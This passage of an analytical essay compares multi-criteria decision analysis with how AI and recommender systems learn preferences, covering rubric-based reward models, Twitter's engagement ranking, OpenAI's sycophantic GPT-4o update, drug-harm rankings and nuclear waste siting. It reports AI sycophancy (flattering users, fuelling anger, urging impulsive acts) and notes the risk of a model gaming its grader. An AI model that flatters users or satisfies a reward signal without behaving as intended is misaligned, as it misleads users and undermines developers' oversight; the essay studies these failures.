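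The case for the two-stage model therefore rests on the patterns it reveals in people's preferences. For one participant, the fitted curves show that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum can't represent either pattern. However, the two-stage model predicted 78% of this participant's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

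The simulations show that the method can recover a threshold when someone uses one, but not that a threshold in a real person's curve corresponds to anything she thought. Researchers could help to settle this by showing the participant the curves next to a rival model's, as was done at the food charity, and then giving her new cases for which the two models make different predictions.

### Explicit criteria in AI training

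Developers of language models have also started to use criteria in reward models, so that people can see why an answer got its score. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) review several approaches in *From Constitutions to Control*. Fine-Grained RLHF and Safe RLHF model different properties of an answer separately. Rule-Based Rewards starts from written rules, and rubric-based methods have a language model grade each answer against a list of criteria, usually with weights that developers set by hand. Compositional preference models estimate the weights from preferences, but for a small, fixed set of attributes.

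In September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues extended this to a list of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to derive the criteria from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They wanted the list to cover everything relevant to the reward, each item to describe one behaviour, and a higher score always to mean more of that behaviour. These three requirements closely resemble Roy's conditions for a family of criteria. The researchers also required that a grader be able to score each item reliably, a requirement that an analyst would also recognise.

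Many items rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers used 89 of them. The reward is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + … + w₈₉s₈₉(x, y),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and sᵢ its score on item *i*. To estimate the weights, the researchers took three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded a set of answers on every item and also ranked the answers under the guidance of the constitution. The fitted weights are those that best reproduce the rankings.

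People wrote the constitution, but a language model compared the answers, so the weights summarise the model's judgements rather than anyone's preferences. The rankings can also depart from the constitution, which discourages sycophancy even though the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. A developer might not have noticed this in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. The retrained models' ratings of a poem or an argument then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

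Gaebler and colleagues also changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set, and trained the model on those answers. These changes had the intended effects. For example, raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made answers more conservative, including on political topics left out of the training, but had little effect on how harmful the answers were.

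The list of criteria also limits which biases a reward model can learn. In another experiment, the researchers altered the preference data to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the language model, but the rubric-based ones mostly did not. The rubric has an item for treating people differently, but it doesn't record which group benefits, so the reward model had no direct way to learn a preference for the stereotype. The same restriction could prevent a reward model from learning a legitimate preference that the list leaves out.

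When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, the models gave more helpful, and therefore more harmful, answers to dangerous requests. They present adjusting the weight as a way to choose a balance. For some requests, a developer may not want a balance, and a veto like ELECTRE's would express that better than a large negative weight. A model under stronger training may also learn to satisfy the grader without behaving as intended. Choosing from a fixed set of answers gives it little opportunity to do so, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open what would happen with full reinforcement learning.

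Developers could fit the same weights to people's rankings or ask people for the weights directly. Asking directly would bring back the problems of structured elicitation on a larger scale. About 60% of the 329 items concern being helpful or avoiding harm, so people who started from equal weights would give those two topics about 60% of the total weight before considering how much either mattered. An analyst would probably begin with the researchers' eight broad families of items and describe a specific improvement in each.

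## Evidence from systems and decisions in real use

Someone who picks the worse of two answers in an experiment loses almost nothing, but in real use a website's model of its visitors determines what they read, and a government's ranking of sites may determine who lives near nuclear waste. Real use also involves decisions that experiments usually settle in advance, such as who chooses the signal to learn from, who sits on the panel and who can overrule the result. However, companies and governments seldom give outsiders a comparison group to examine. They also seldom measure what people wanted except through the signal the system already uses, so a site that learns from clicks tends to report its success in clicks.

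### What Twitter's users thought of its ranking

Twitter is a rare case in which outsiders collected a second measure. In April 2023 its algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger for at least two minutes. Users could also switch to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023.

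Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the participant's chronological feed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each post, they reported what they thought the author was feeling, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the post changed their own view of that side.

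The table gives the difference between the algorithm's posts and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

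Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Judged by behaviour, users prefer the algorithm's choices. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they liked those choices only slightly more overall than the latest posts from accounts they followed, and they liked the algorithm's political choices less than those latest posts.

One explanation is that engagement partly reflects impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. The platform in the model tries to maximise users' welfare but can observe only their engagement.

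A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that opening the app brings a woman one post with news of her friends, worth 4 points to her on reflection. Every further post costs her 1 point, because she would rather be doing something else. After each post, impulse carries her on to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise she stops to think, and leaves. On average she sees p/(1 − p) extra posts, so a visit is worth

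4 − p/(1 − p).

With *p* at 0.5, she sees two posts and the visit is worth 3 points. If the platform makes its feed more compelling and *p* rises to 0.75, she sees four posts and the visit is worth 1 point. Engagement has doubled, but she has lost two-thirds of the benefit. At 0.9 a visit would be worth −5 points, so on reflection she deletes the app, and engagement drops from four posts to none. In their full model, Kleinberg and his colleagues derive both long sessions that give users very little and steady gains in engagement that end with people going "cold turkey".

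More engagement can be a good sign. If the platform had found her a second post about her friends, she would have stayed longer and been glad she did. The model specifies when engagement and welfare rise together and when they diverge, but the number of posts viewed isn't enough to tell which conditions hold.

The audit is consistent with this model but doesn't prove it. People may answer a survey with what they think they ought to want, and someone who says she doesn't want angry political posts may still value knowing what makes her side angry. The algorithm's posts also made readers slightly happier, along with angrier, sadder and more anxious. The audit does show that the algorithm isn't simply reproducing users' decisions about whom to follow, since the chronological feed already reflects those.

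### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed for each person. From the roughly twenty posts the person had judged, they chose the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and they contained less political hostility.

Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer posts by their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the opponents. Ranking posts by people's considered answers may therefore also give them a feed that confirms what they already believe. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced the hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. This works because many posts tied, but it adds a goal chosen by the researchers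 rather than the users.

The simulation drew on only twenty posts per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by opponents, and users might want to see those. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

It is less clear whether such feeds have lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrew Guess and others, who changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the opposing party. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they reranked the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people less content expressing partisan hostility for ten days made them warmer towards the other party by about 2 points out of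 100, and showing them more made them colder by a similar amount. These experiments had control groups, which field evidence usually lacks, but they mainly measured political feeling rather than whether people got the feed they wanted.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

A platform might try to avoid the problem by asking people directly whether they liked something. ChatGPT does this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Pressing one is a deliberate judgement on an answer, so it is closer to a stated preference than to a click.

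On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

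OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The arithmetic resembles that of an additive value function. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the flattering answer win by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the candid answer's lead on the main signal is unchanged and that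 signal still has the larger weight.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI says it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in such tests. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if it has other faults. Apart from the testers' unease, all the evidence came from users' immediate reactions or from tests designed for other problems.

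OpenAI's account leaves the cause uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company wrote that each "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish the weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. It also didn't publish how many users disliked the new model. The episode shows that OpenAI later rejected what its reward signals had produced, but it's weaker evidence of what most users would have said about the flattering version after a month of using it.

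In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This problem differs from impulsive choice, because a person can sincerely approve of each reassuring answer and still regret, a few weeks later, that nobody disagreed with her. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer doesn't record her view of the whole series.

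### Ranking the harms of drugs

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) is a well-known public case of structured elicitation. In October 2009 the British home secretary dismissed the psychiatrist David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt criticised the government's cannabis policy. Nutt then founded an independent committee of drug specialists. In 2010 the committee and two invited experts held the one-day workshop whose results the paper reports.

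The panel scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, including death, dependence and loss of relationships, and seven covered harm to others, including crime, family troubles and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and zero meant no harm. The panel then weighted the criteria using swing weighting and added up each drug's weighted scores. Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Cannabis scored 20 and ecstasy 9.

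| Drug | Points for harm to users | Points for harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Harm to others put alcohol on top. The panel had given 46% of the total weight to harm to users and 54% to harm to others. Dividing the points in the table by these weights gives each drug a score out of 100 on each side: about 57 and 85 for alcohol, and 80 and 31 for crack. If *w* is the share of the weight on harm to users, crack overtakes alcohol when

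80w + 31(1 − w) > 57w + 85(1 − w),

which requires *w* to exceed about 0.7. Someone could therefore disagree quite strongly with the panel about this weight and still put alcohol first. But a parent who wants to know which drug would do most damage to her son, and so sets *w* near 1, would put alcohol below both crack and heroin.

Critics objected to the panel, the weights and the purpose of the ranking. The panel knew a great deal about drugs, but expertise in pharmacology doesn't settle how much a burglary matters compared with an overdose, which is a question of values. The model included no weights from people who use drugs, or from the families and neighbours who live with the consequences. Nutt and his co-authors accepted that weighting rests on judgement, and argued that a group of experts working towards agreement was the best way to do it. That is a good argument for the scores but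 a weaker one for the weights, because agreement among specialists doesn't show that their weights are right.

Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argued against the idea of a single ranking in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011). One problem is that harm to others depends on how many people use a drug. Suppose 30 million people use one drug and each does 1 unit of harm to others, while 300,000 people use a second drug and each does 20 units. The first drug does five times as much harm in total, but the second does twenty times as much per user. A health minister dividing up a treatment budget might want the totals, but a legislator deciding whether to legalise the second drug needs to know what would happen if more people took it, and neither figure shows that. Stephen Rolles and Fiona Measham also argued in 2011 that such scores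 can't separate the harm a drug does from the harm caused by banning it, such as violence between dealers.

The original paper had already acknowledged that legal status and availability affect many of the harms, and that the panel had left out benefits. Nutt still thought an imperfect ranking with visible assumptions was better than a legal classification with hidden ones. He has a point, since a critic can take the published weights and calculate what a different set would imply, as above, whereas the government's drug classes offer nothing comparable.

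Other panels have repeated the exercise. In 2015 Jan van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues reported that scores from 40 experts across the European Union correlated almost perfectly with the British ones. In 2019 Yvonne Bonomo and colleagues had 25 Australian experts score 22 drugs, and alcohol again scored highest, with 77 points. These results show that the British findings were not peculiar to one small group. They do much less to address the objection about values, because the new panels also consisted of specialists and used the same criteria, and Nutt co-wrote both papers. If specialists tend to care about different harms from the public, more panels of specialists will keep producing the same result.

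The British government didn't reorder its drug classes to match the study's findings. It had no obligation to, because Nutt's committee was independent and the minister who would have had to act on the findings was never its client. The study therefore lacked what decision analysts call a decision maker, although its model was careful.

### Where to bury nuclear waste

US law required the Department of Energy to recommend three sites for detailed study as a possible repository for highly radioactive waste. The department's first comparison of five candidate sites drew heavy criticism, so it commissioned a year-long formal multi-criteria analysis to help it choose. Miley Merkhofer and Ralph Keeney described the analysis in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1987). Technical specialists estimated how each site would perform on safety,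 environmental damage, social effects and cost, and the department's managers supplied the value judgements.

| Site | Rock | Rank in the analysis | Recommended in May 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | tuff | 1 | yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | salt | 2 | no |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | salt | 3 | yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | salt | 4 | no |
| Hanford, Washington | basalt | 5 | yes |

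The department recommended the sites ranked first, third and fifth. It included Hanford mainly because it wanted to study different kinds of rock.

That reason has merit because the analysis scored sites one at a time, but the department had to choose a set of three. Suppose each site has a 20% chance of proving unsuitable. The chance of losing two sites is 4% if their risks are unrelated, but 20% if the risk comes entirely from a property of salt that they share. A lower-ranked site in basalt can therefore add more to the set than a higher-ranked one in salt. Independence fails here because the value of one site depends on which others are in the set, and a ranking of single sites can't represent that dependence.

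But variety of rock alone doesn't explain why Deaf Smith County replaced Richton Dome, which ranked higher and is also salt. Critics in the affected states and in Congress suspected that officials had chosen the sites before the analysis. The analysis couldn't prove this, but it made the departure from its ranking visible, so the department had to justify it. In December 1987 Congress stopped work on the Texas and Washington sites and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, which had ranked first in the analysis. But the model had never included the judgements of people in Nevada. The state fought the plan for decades, and the repository never opened.

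### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, to help it pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or propose new ones (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). This form of direct elicitation assumes that people can predict how a general rule would affect particular conversations.

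OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an indirect way of eliciting people's preferences. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on contested matters, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model had written three of the answers to represent different views of the ideal answer, and GPT-4o had written the fourth. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave.

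To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the document and rank the same answers. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI could have measured how much by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with a deliberately different one.

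The exercise led OpenAI to clarify its rule on political persuasion, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The version that OpenAI (2025) published that October allows political content for a broad audience, regardless of topic, politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

OwnYourAI also lists two proposals that many participants supported but OpenAI didn't adopt at the time: political content tailored to the individual, and erotica for consenting adults. The company considered the first too risky because somebody could use it to target voters on a large scale, and wanted more research and safeguards before allowing the second. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to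 ‘treat adults like adults’*. The announcement doesn't show whether the survey influenced it.

The questions didn't cover a risk of tailored persuasion. In one example from the October rules, a father of two who plans to vote for one candidate asks ChatGPT to change his mind. The model is allowed to give him general arguments for the other candidate but not to tailor them to him, because anyone could then pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant ranking answers to that prompt would naturally ask which is most useful to the father, and would have no reason to think about who else might send the same message. OpenAI recognises that people judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It also never asked them whether the changes it had inferred were what they meant, a check that an MCDA analyst would regard as part of the method.

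### From rankings to reasons

After ranking the answers to a prompt, each of the same participants also rated six criteria from −10, for something the answer should avoid, to 10, for something it should do, and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results for 986 prompts, with about 15,000 criteria, in *CoVal*. For a question about whether a basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and didn't want any hint that poor people are lazy.

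To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it meets. Each contributes

m · n^(1/4),

where *m* is its average rating and *n* the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 12 points. One that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10, because nobody else saw it. The formula protects unusual concerns from being swamped, but it also gives one emphatic person nearly as much influence as sixteen moderate ones. A shorter version of the data keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

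They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, a typical participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Averaging cancels out both individual mistakes and individual tastes, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much people really disagreed. All the answers started from the one the original group liked best, which made them harder to tell apart.

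This is closer to MCDA than rankings alone, since a reader can see why a score is high and dispute a criterion. But it still lacks the discussion that MCDA involves. Participants who wanted an answer about polygyny in Senegal to avoid moral or religious commentary never met those who wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and nobody asked either group what they would accept.

### Two ways to be wrong

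Twitter and OpenAI erred in inferring what people wanted from clicks or thumb ratings. Both had records from millions of people, and more records of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Twitter's error showed up in a survey about individual posts. OpenAI's showed up in testers' impressions of ChatGPT, which the company overruled, and then in the reaction after release. The remedy is a second measure, such as a survey or testers' impressions, that the system isn't trained on and that somebody has the authority to act on.

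The drug panel and the Department of Energy made their value judgements explicit, so critics could find which weight mattered or which consideration was missing. But each relied on the judgements of only one sort of expert. Another round with the same sort of expert can't reveal this weakness, just as collecting more clicks can't reveal that people clicked on impulse.

The errors also differ in how far they spread before anyone can correct them. According to OpenAI, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when the flattering update came out, so the mistake reached many people within days, but the company could undo it as quickly. The siting decision took years to make, and people fought over it for decades.

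An explicit model does make the second kind of error easier to investigate. To find out whether alcohol came first because the drug panel's membership was narrow, researchers wouldn't need to repeat the whole exercise. They could ask drug users, their families and their neighbours how much of the weight should go to harm to users and how much to harm to others, after describing both groups of harms. If few people gave harm to users more than 70%, the balance between the two groups would not explain any disagreement between the public and the panel over first place, and researchers could turn to the scores and the weights within each group.
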